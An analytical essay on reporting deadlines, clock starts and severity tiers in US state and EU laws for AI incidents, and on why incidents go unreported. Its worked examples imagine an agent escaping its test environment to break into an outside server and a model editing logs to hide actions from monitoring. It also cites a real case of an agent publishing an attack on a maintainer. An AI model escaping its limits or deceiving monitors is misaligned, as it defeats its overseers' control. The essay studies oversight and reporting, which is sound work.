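# Deadlines and severity tiers in AI incident reporting, and their effect on under-reporting

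## What incident reporting rules do and how reports go missing

Incident reporting is the practice of telling a designated body that something has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, in an activity that can hurt people. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants already do it. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require it, or will soon require it, of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The US state laws identify these models by a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. The deadlines in these laws vary with the severity of the event. A short deadline can speed up reports but can also cause some incidents to go unreported, so it is unclear whether it brings more incidents to an authority's attention or fewer.

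Suppose a frontier developer is testing an AI agent, a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Staff believe the test environment has no route to the internet. On Tuesday night the agent finds one, logs in to an unconnected company's server with a password left in a public file, reads a list of documents and returns to its task. It deletes nothing and hurts nobody. On Friday morning an engineer notices strange traffic in the logs, and by the following Wednesday the team is sure what happened. Does the developer have to tell anyone?

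### The parts of a rule

A reporting rule must specify who reports and to whom. The developer is the obvious party to report here, but the server's owner may have noticed the intruder first, and a law that applies only to frontier developers does not require that owner to report. The report might go to an emergency office, a specialist regulator or a prosecutor.

The rule must also define which events count. The break-in is an incident in the broad sense because an AI system escaped its intended limits. It may also be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Each law defines a narrower class of reportable events, such as the "critical safety incident" in California and New York or the "serious incident" in the EU, using a severity threshold based on the harm done, the risk shown or the type of event. The agent's break-in to the server is a borderline case because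 most policy definitions are based on actual harm, while some broader ones also include potential harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

A rule also sets the reporting window, which is the time allowed, and the clock start, which is the moment the window begins. The deadline depends on both. With a three-day window that starts when the break-in occurs, the report is due on Friday night, hours after the engineer first looked at the logs. If the clock starts at discovery, the developer has until Monday. If it starts only when staff are sure, the deadline is Saturday of the following week, eleven days after the break-in.

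The literature on designing incident reporting systems for AI tends to omit deadlines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists four things to specify: the reportable events, the information to include, the parties who must or may report, and the recipients. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven dimensions, which range from the policy goal to the anonymity of reporters but do not include timing. Financial regulators have given timing more thought. The Financial Stability Board (2023), which coordinates them internationally, made separate recommendations on choosing triggers for cyber incident reports, calibrating the first reporting window, phasing reports, and keeping reports timely when the trigger depends on judging whether an incident is material.

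### Who hears about it

A report to an authority is usually confidential. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the Californian and New York laws do not require public disclosure. Reports under the EU AI Act go to different parts of the EU system, with no mandate to pool or publish them. Bommasani and colleagues see a case for confidentiality, because reports may contain proprietary information, and suggest that agencies could pass anonymised findings to other developers. Anyone trying to count missing reports therefore cannot conclude that the developer failed to report the break-in because there is no public trace of it, and cannot count a candid blog post as a filing.

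Disclosure to investors depends on a different test, materiality, which is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. A harmless break-in at a very large company could easily fail that test, even though a safety authority would want to know about it. Investor disclosure also misses private companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches AI incidents to the risk disclosures of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had to leave OpenAI out of its sample, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any registrant except Alphabet.

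Developers also exchange safety information among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the developers' industry body for a US government workshop, describes this as a continuous exchange among many parties, whereas a report typically goes one way, from company to authority, within a set time. A reporting mandate cannot replace incident response, which is the separate work of containing the event and recovering from it.

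### What the reports are for

The right reporting window depends on what the authority plans to do with the report. For emergency response, hours can matter. The password is still in a public file, and another developer may be running a similar test tonight, so a three-line message on Friday would do more good than a full account a month later.

Reports meant to help the whole industry learn have nearly the opposite requirements. Other developers will want to know how the agent escaped and why no alarm went off, but the developer reporting the incident may not know for weeks. A report due within a day or two will contain very little of this information.

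Accountability requires a firm deadline, short or long, after which failing to report is a breach, and a statement the authority can hold the developer to. Accountability may also improve behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of data breaches to US state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice. But the prospect of a fine changes what people are willing to write down. According to Wei and Heim, systems that serve both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals often call for opposite designs.

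The remaining purpose of incident reporting is to provide evidence for policy. Bommasani and colleagues call adverse event reporting a first step toward judging the costs and benefits of regulation from data. For this purpose, a report that arrives six months late is almost as useful as a punctual one, while a missing report distorts the count. Much of the disagreement over deadlines seems to me to be about speed in general, although only emergency response depends on getting reports within hours.

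The Frontier Model Forum warns against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. Its members are the companies that would have to file, so they have an interest in longer deadlines, but the warning is sound when the aim of reporting is learning. It applies less to emergency notices, which can go out before the analysis is done. Short deadlines also strain staff. *Lessons from The Financial Stability Board’s Report on Cyber Incident Reporting*, an opinion piece from NYU, puts the worldwide shortage of information security professionals at about 3.4 million and argues that heavy reporting duties take these people away from security work. In the first days after a break-in, the engineer who understands the logs is probably also the one who has to fix the vulnerability.

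### Why grave events get short windows

A reporting tier is a class of events with the same deadline and required report contents. California's law, for instance, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours to report those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Waiting to report an incident makes the report more accurate but leaves less time to limit the harm. An hour's delay may do more harm when the incident is severe, while an extra hour of analysis is about as useful as it would be for a minor one. The best time to report therefore comes earlier as severity rises. Severity tiers also spare the authority a flood of urgent notices about trivial faults, and Bommasani and colleagues add that the amount of supporting documentation can rise with severity.

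This reasoning assumes that the harm is still unfolding. If a grave event is over and cannot recur, reporting it within 24 hours achieves little. The reasoning also assumes that the developer knows the tier. On Friday morning the engineer has seen some odd traffic but doesn't know whether the agent read a list of documents or copied a hospital's patient records. Staff must therefore decide whether the shortest deadline applies before the investigation has established the facts that determine the tier.

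Staged reporting, a short early notice followed by fuller reports, eases the problem. Wei and Heim think it may suit high-severity AI incidents, since the first notice lets an authority decide whether to act while the developer keeps investigating. Someone still has to decide whether the first notice is due. When the Financial Stability Board consulted on cyber reporting, some respondents preferred materiality thresholds to triggers based only on discovery or occurrence, and others said such thresholds are difficult to use.

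### Where reports go missing

Under-reporting is the gap between the number of events a rule was meant to capture and the number that are reported. Events can go unreported in three ways, and late or empty reports are separate problems. In every row of the table except the last, the assumed rule covers any unauthorised entry into an outside system.

| What happens after the break-in | Name | Has the developer broken the rule? |
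|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the developer notices | Detection loss | Often not, if the clock starts at discovery |
| Staff notice, but wrongly decide that the rule does not apply | Classification loss | Usually, though a clock that starts at reasonable belief may excuse an honest mistake |
| Staff decide that the rule applies and send nothing | Filing loss | Yes |
| The report arrives after the window closes | Late report | Yes |
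| The report arrives on time with almost nothing in it | Empty report | Depends on the contents the rule prescribes |
| The rule covers only break-ins that injure someone | Coverage gap | No |

The reporting rate, the share of intended events that developers do report, is the product of three shares:

reporting rate = share detected × share of those classified correctly × share of those filed

If each share is 80%, the reporting rate is about 51%. If developers detect only 30% of events, perfect honesty afterwards cannot lift the rate above 30%. A fine for failing to file acts mainly on the last share, so its effect depends heavily on how much has already gone missing. (The percentages are invented; nobody has published these shares for frontier developers.)

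Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel for public incident databases. It has six filters, from detection of the harm to the database's own definition of scope, and biases multiply from one filter to the next. Acute, dramatic events pass through easily, while slow, diffuse harms tend to drop out. The databases therefore hold a small and skewed sample of incidents.

Automated monitoring can miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those were faults in running services, so the figure does not apply directly to escaping agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, coded 18 incidents involving AI systems and caution that their record includes only departures that somebody observed and disclosed. Employees who notice an incident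 may also not tell anyone else at the company. In their review of American workplaces, *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) note that the process starts with a worker's own report and that many workers may have trouble making one to management. If an engineer sees signs of an incident and tells nobody, the company's lawyers cannot classify it.

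Vague thresholds make it easier for reports to be lost when incidents are classified. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers, faced with unclear US requirements on safety defects, denied that problems were safety-related. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same issues the regulator had identified. Most cases will be less blatant. For example, a team that honestly reads "harm" as "lasting damage" will not report the break-in.

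Individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and liability among their top reasons for not reporting incidents, according to Wei and Heim, who add that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Information is then lost before a report could be filed, which makes the loss harder to detect. A legal duty to report does not guarantee filing. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions.

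The completeness of incident reporting varies widely in other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems. *Spatial Discrepancies Between Health and Social Security Reports*, a study of work injuries and diseases in Brazil, gives an annual average of 170,429 notifications in the health system and 651,341 in the social security records, even though reporting occupational injuries to the health system is mandatory nationwide. These totals are not matched case by case, so their ratio is not a reporting rate, but the health system is clearly missing many cases. Part of the difference between the two fields may be that a wildlife collision embarrasses nobody. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work better for risks that reporters themselves want to see addressed, a condition that an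 escaped AI agent meets only partly at best.

Late and empty reports need to be counted separately because they don't lower the reporting rate. A notice that reaches the authority in March about a January break-in is too late for the emergency response, though it is still useful as evidence for policy. An empty report can meet the deadline and be useless for both purposes. Sidhu and colleagues caution that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. A shorter deadline could therefore produce more on-time reports with less information in each.

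### Gaps in coverage

Developers sometimes don't report an incident because the law doesn't require them to. Some US states used to exempt breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, so companies did not report thefts even when the intruder also took the encryption key and could read the files. Stricter enforcement would not have helped, because the companies were not breaking the law. Wei and Heim report that states which closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

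AI rules can have gaps of the same kind. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that definitions and thresholds determine which incidents a framework detects, so poor design creates blind spots. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a theft causes neither, the lack of a report is not evidence of whether the developer obeys the law, and a longer deadline would not lead to more reports of such thefts.

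The widest gap is the absence of any reporting rule. A separate survey, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Gomez et al., 2026), found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of serious incident reporting and 78 confirmed absences. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany. In most of the other eight, the developer in the example could write up the break-in, report it to no one outside the company and still be in full compliance.

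## What the current laws require, and when the clock starts

California's law on critical safety incidents has applied since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Their definitions are nearly identical because New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, and Illinois drew on both. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the states also start the clock at different moments. The EU has two reporting duties, one for general-purpose models and another for AI systems in high-risk uses.

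The US rules come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) |
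|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations) | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Frontier developers | Providers of these models (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Reportable events | Four types of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
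| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Clock start | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the Code, awareness that the model was involved | Awareness of the incident |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate tier | No separate tier |
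| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information |
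| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Who has to report

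In the three states, every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. The statutes define those with more than $500 million in annual revenue as "large frontier developers" and give them extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Some secondary accounts suggest that only large developers must report incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* presents New York's law as one for companies above the $500 million threshold, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* lists incident reporting among the duties of large developers. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* correctly lists it as a duty of frontier developers generally.

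Revenue affects who can be penalized, because all three penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up could train a model using more than 10^26 operations while its revenue for the previous calendar year was still small. If it found a critical safety incident and didn't report it, it would be breaking the law in all three states, but the penalty clauses would not apply to it.

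The count of operations includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, so a company can pass the 10^26 threshold by continuing to train a model it already has. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a model becomes a frontier model only once its training has used that much computing. The reporting duty applies only to incidents that concern frontier models. Read literally, it might therefore exclude an incident halfway through a company's first large run, when the company is a frontier developer but may not yet have a frontier model.

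New York's law also limits its coverage to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. It exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

### Which events count

The four types of critical safety incident are the same in all three states:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters set in training), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
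- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault,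 extortion or theft if a person committed it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property. "Material" in these definitions does not mean important to investors.

Deception of the developer is the only type of incident that a company must report before any harm occurs. Companies must report the other types only after an injury, a death or some other harm, so incidents of those types that cause no harm can go unreported.

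The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident than the reporting rules do. They count theft of model weights that leads to property damage, even when nobody is hurt. The wider definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. It does not widen the developer's duty to report, so an employee may have legal protection for work on thefts that the developer need not report.

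### Discovery, determination and reasonable belief

SB 53 gives a Californian developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, but discovery is not among the twelve terms the law defines. It could mean when an automated alert first flags the event, when staff have good reason to think a critical safety incident has occurred, or when an investigation confirms it.

The act's text gives some support for starting the clock early. The California Legislature said the act should be construed liberally to serve its purposes, and found that timely reporting is essential for authorities to learn promptly of emerging risks. If the clock started only when a developer finished its own investigation, the developer would control its own deadline.

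Other parts of the act favour a later start. A report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which nobody can do from an alert alone. The act also distinguishes discovering an incident from discovering "information about" one, a phrase it uses for facts that emerge after the first report. An alert seems closer to information about an incident than to the discovery of one. The middle reading, under which the clock starts when staff have good reason to believe an incident has occurred, fits these provisions best, but the wording does not settle the matter.

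New York's drafters kept most of California's reporting clause but replaced the part that sets the deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, from the insurance and risk publisher IRMI, reprints this wording. The sensible reading is that the 72 hours run from whichever moment comes first. The "or" could also mean that meeting either deadline is enough, which would let a developer wait for a formal determination. But a company that has properly determined that an incident occurred must already have had facts to support a reasonable belief, so under that reading the reasonable-belief deadline would never force anyone to report.

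Illinois avoids the difficulty by dropping the word "determination". Its 72 hours run only from facts that support a reasonable belief.

In both states, the test depends on what the developer has learned, regardless of what its managers have concluded. If an engineer has seen logs that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that an incident occurred, the clock is running, even if the company's lawyers haven't yet decided how to classify the event. But neither statute settles whose knowledge counts as the developer's. In a large company, a contractor may see the decisive facts days before anyone with authority to file a report does.

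All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Imminent danger alone does not trigger the deadline, because the event must also qualify as a critical safety incident. For this tier, New York and Illinois use California's wording, so the clock starts when the developer "discovers" the danger. The most urgent deadline in each law therefore has the least precise starting point. A developer can also know about an incident for a week before it learns that someone's life is at risk, and the 24 hours start only then.

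The 24-hour notice goes to whatever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, and not necessarily to the office that collects incident reports. California and New York make their ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves some doubt about whether an urgent notice replaces the ordinary report. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that in New York a developer has to alert the police within a day and still report to the state within 72 hours. The Illinois clause has no "subject to" and is most naturally read as requiring both.

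### What a report contains and who reads it

The state offices must set up a reporting channel that asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Illinois explicitly requires developers to provide the first three. No statute requires the first report to include a cause, an estimate of the number of people affected, or a plan to prevent a repeat. The required information is limited enough for a developer to provide within 72 hours.

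Each state allows a developer to file an amended report when it learns more, but none requires it. A developer could send a three-sentence report on the third day, finish a thorough investigation two months later and keep the results to itself without breaching the reporting clause. New York may close this gap, because its law lets the responsible office consider extra reporting requirements, including information from after an incident.

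In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois requires reports to both its emergency management and homeland security agency and its Attorney General, who is the only official able to sue for a penalty. New York created an office inside its financial regulator to receive them, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Infobae reported that DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026. According to WRFA, the office's first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act.

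In all three states, members of the public can report suspected incidents. The offices must review developers' reports, but they only "may" review the public's, so an outsider's report of an incident that a developer missed or concealed might never be read.

The reports are exempt from public records requests, but officials can share them with other parts of government. In California and Illinois, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before doing so, while New York leaves this to the office's discretion. A wider audience receives only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. California's first summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. WRFA describes New York's summary as public, but the statute requires DIGIT only to send it to the governor and legislative leaders.

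New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered with them. The lists will show which companies ought to be reporting, but not how many incidents each has reported. Large developers must also send each state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule they set, which in New York and Illinois requires the state's agreement. Officials could learn from these summaries about an event that fits none of the four definitions, if the developer chose to mention it.

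### What happens to a developer that stays silent

California's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. All three penalty clauses apply to a failure to report "as required", which seems to include a late report, but they do not specify how much smaller the penalty should be for a late report than for no report. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share.

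None of the three laws contains a safe harbour, which would protect those who report as required from some penalties or liability. However, their ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that reports on the third day and finds on the tenth that it misread the logs should therefore have little to fear from that ban. The exception does not protect the developer from lawsuits over the incident itself.

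It is too early to see the effect of the two newer laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Some of that law's duties, including independent audits, start only in 2028, but the reporting section has no such delay.

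### The two European duties

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models, though summaries of the law often treat them as one. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws, so the Act covers some developers that those laws do not.

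Both duties concern serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no billion-dollar minimum for property harm, and a breach of fundamental rights can count even when nobody is physically harmed.

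Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete first report and finish it later. In some cases the clock can start when the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital learns of a serious incident on day 5 and tells the provider on day 20, a 15-day limit counted from day 5 expires the day the provider is told.

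The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 has little to apply to before then.

Frontier developers are more directly concerned with Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It sets no number of days. A provider must track serious incidents, document them and report relevant information "without undue delay". The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign as a way to demonstrate compliance. A signatory's first report is due within:

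- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

These windows start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Suspicion of a causal link can be enough if the link is reasonably likely. The signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution. The American statutes have no comparable system of staged reporting. The Code also covers thefts of weights that injure nobody, which fall outside the reporting duty in all three states. A developer that has not signed the Code must still meet Article 55, which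 sets no deadline beyond reporting without "undue delay".

The EU sets its reporting deadlines by the kind of harm that has occurred, and allows more time to report a death than a damaged power grid. The American 24-hour tier applies when harm is still a threat. The American criterion is better for emergency response because it identifies events in which someone can still intervene.

The maximum fine under Article 55 is also much larger than any in the state laws. For a developer with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum would be 3% of that, or $300 million, which is a hundred times the highest penalty in New York or Illinois.

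### China's rules and a possible federal standard

China's deadlines are shorter than those in any of these laws, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents in general. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively major incident or worse, and most other network operators have four hours. Operators must then submit a fuller report within 30 days after dealing with the incident. The rules cover AI developers because they run networks, and an AI system's misbehaviour must be reported only if it causes a cybersecurity incident that is at least relatively major.

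The US has no federal equivalent of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, so it imposes no deadlines. Each of the three states can designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer may then comply by following those. The states' terms differ in whether they would still receive reports, which matters for counting incidents. New York would require copies of the federal reports at the same time they are sent to the federal government, while California would accept a federal regime under which the state received nothing. Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also required independent audits.

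### One incident, several due dates

Suppose a frontier model is working on its developer's own software. On day 0 it edits the activity logs so that the monitoring system misses some of its actions, in circumstances serious enough to make this a critical safety incident. On day 20 an automated check flags a gap in the logs. By day 22 engineers have recovered enough of the missing entries to support a reasonable belief that the model deceived the monitoring system, and on day 30 an internal review confirms it.

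Each due date is the day on which the clock starts plus the length of the window:

| If the clock starts at | 24-hour window | 72-hour window | 15-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event (day 0) | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 15 |
| The automated alert (day 20) | Day 21 | Day 23 | Day 35 |
| Reasonable belief (day 22) | Day 23 | Day 25 | Day 37 |
| Confirmation (day 30) | Day 31 | Day 33 | Day 45 |

The New York and Illinois reports are both due on day 25. California's is due on day 35 if an alert counts as discovery, day 37 if discovery means reasonable belief, and day 45 if it means confirmation. Because California's law doesn't define "discovery", the due date can vary by ten days. By comparison, replacing California's 15 days with New York's 72 hours, without changing when the clock starts, would make the report due twelve days earlier.

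A longer investigation would reverse the order of the deadlines. If confirmation had come on day 33, a 72-hour window starting at confirmation would have ended on day 36, a day later than a 15-day window starting at the alert. The 72-hour deadline falls later whenever confirmation comes more than twelve days after the alert. The Paypers correctly calls New York's window "considerably shorter" than California's, but which authority hears first also depends on when each window starts.

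The start of the clock matters most in the tier with the shortest deadline. If the incident also poses an imminent risk to life, and each step of the investigation reveals as much about this danger as about the incident, the 24-hour notice is due on day 21, 23 or 31, depending on what counts as discovering the danger. If it is due on day 31, the emergency notice could lawfully arrive six days after New York's ordinary report.

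Nobody at the developer knew that anything had happened for the first 20 days, so none of these clocks could have produced a report in that time. Starting the clock at the event would not have helped, because even the 15-day window would have closed before the alert. The authorities could have received a report in the first week only if the developer had detected the incident earlier.

From January 2027, a developer whose model is available in New York will have to report by day 25, regardless of California's deadline, and will probably send the same short report to every state at once. California's 15-day deadline could still matter for a model that a company trains and uses only in California, because the RAISE Act does not cover models with no presence in New York. The Illinois reporting clause has no such territorial limit. On its face, it requires a report within 72 hours even for an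 incident in a California laboratory, though a developer might well dispute whether Illinois can enforce that.

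## How severity thresholds sort incidents, and what falls below them

A reporting deadline applies only to events above the severity threshold. Lawmakers can define that threshold by the harm an event caused, by the risk it revealed, or by a list of event types that are always reportable. Most laws combine these methods, which differ in what a developer must know to tell whether an event is reportable.

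### Harm, risk and lists

The EU AI Act judges the severity of an incident mostly by the harm it causes. A single death makes an incident serious, whatever the model did to bring it about. This test keeps trivial faults from being reported to the authority and is fairly easy to check afterwards. But it applies only once somebody has been hurt, and the developer can act on it only after learning of the injury.

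California's clause on deceptive models bases its threshold on risk and requires no injury. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) contains a more detailed risk test. It supplements the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's rulebook for IT failures and cyberattacks at banks and other financial firms. A cyber threat is "significant" if it could affect critical functions, clients or other firms, has a high probability of materialising, and could then meet at least one of the main tests for a major incident. Firms may report such threats but do not have to. The probability condition is the weak point, because two honest firms can disagree about whether the same threat meets it.

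Public health offers the best-known list. Annex 2 of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations requires countries to notify the WHO of any occurrence of smallpox, wild-type poliovirus, SARS or a new influenza subtype that infects people, however mild the case, so a health ministry does not have to judge severity before reporting. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, call this list the clearest precedent for triggers based on the type of event alone. The drawback is that a list contains only what its drafters thought of. The WHO rules partly make up for this by treating the risk of international spread as a separate ground for notification.

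The methods give different results for the first example, in which an agent broke into an unconnected company's server. A harm test excludes the incident because the agent did no harm. A risk test might include it, depending on what staff think the agent could have done on a more valuable server. If the list included any unauthorised entry into an outside system, the engineer could decide in a minute whether the incident qualified.

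### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues set out to decide when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. They reviewed SB 53, the EU AI Act, the EU Code of Practice and reporting systems in other industries, and reduced 27 candidate criteria to eight. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor also records how confident the answer is.
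2. Is the system in scope, or does an exclusion such as military use apply?
3. Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
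5. Does the harm fall into one of ten categories, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders in a way that calls for joint action?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Was this a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, from a failure that could also affect other developers or countries?

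Criteria 3, 5, 6 and 7 can lead to escalation, which means an international response. A near miss that meets criterion 8 leads to an alert. The assessor discards everything else.

Early reports rarely contain enough information to answer these questions, so under the framework, assessors assume the worst case that the evidence allows. For irreversible harm, they estimate *D*, the share of the change from the pre-incident state that nobody can undo. They estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the effects on society. A company may be able to switch off a poisoned model at once (*D* near 0) but be unable to repair the model's weights without retraining (*D* near 1). The first decision uses the highest value of *D* consistent with the first report, because if the rating is too low, some responses can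 become impossible before it is corrected. A national rule could use the same principle to choose a reporting tier before the investigation ends, though this would cause more false alarms.

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten real cases:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked group used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure (2025) | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
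| Grok users made non-consensual sexualised images, up to about 6,700 an hour (2026) | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions, with the images treated as one incident |
| Researchers found an exposed database of AI agent accounts at the platform Moltbook (2026) | Alert | Near miss that could recur on other platforms |
| Psychological harm linked to chatbots (2025 onwards) | Escalate | Cross-border and irreversible harm, including deaths |
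| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code (2026) | Alert | Little harm so far, but a hazard if it became common |
| Alleged ricin plot in India (2025) | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Reported AI targeting by the Israeli military in Gaza (2024) | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in Canada by a person whose violent chats OpenAI's systems had flagged (2026) | Discard | AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause |
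| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence (2024–2026) | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Russian-linked network seeded the web with disinformation for AI models to learn from (2024 onwards) | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |

The criteria worked best on events with a clear beginning and a traceable AI role, such as the espionage campaign. The ricin case would have moved from "discard" to immediate escalation at criterion 3 if investigators had confirmed a single fact, that an AI system helped to make the poison. The police and the AI company are the ones likely to know whether it did.

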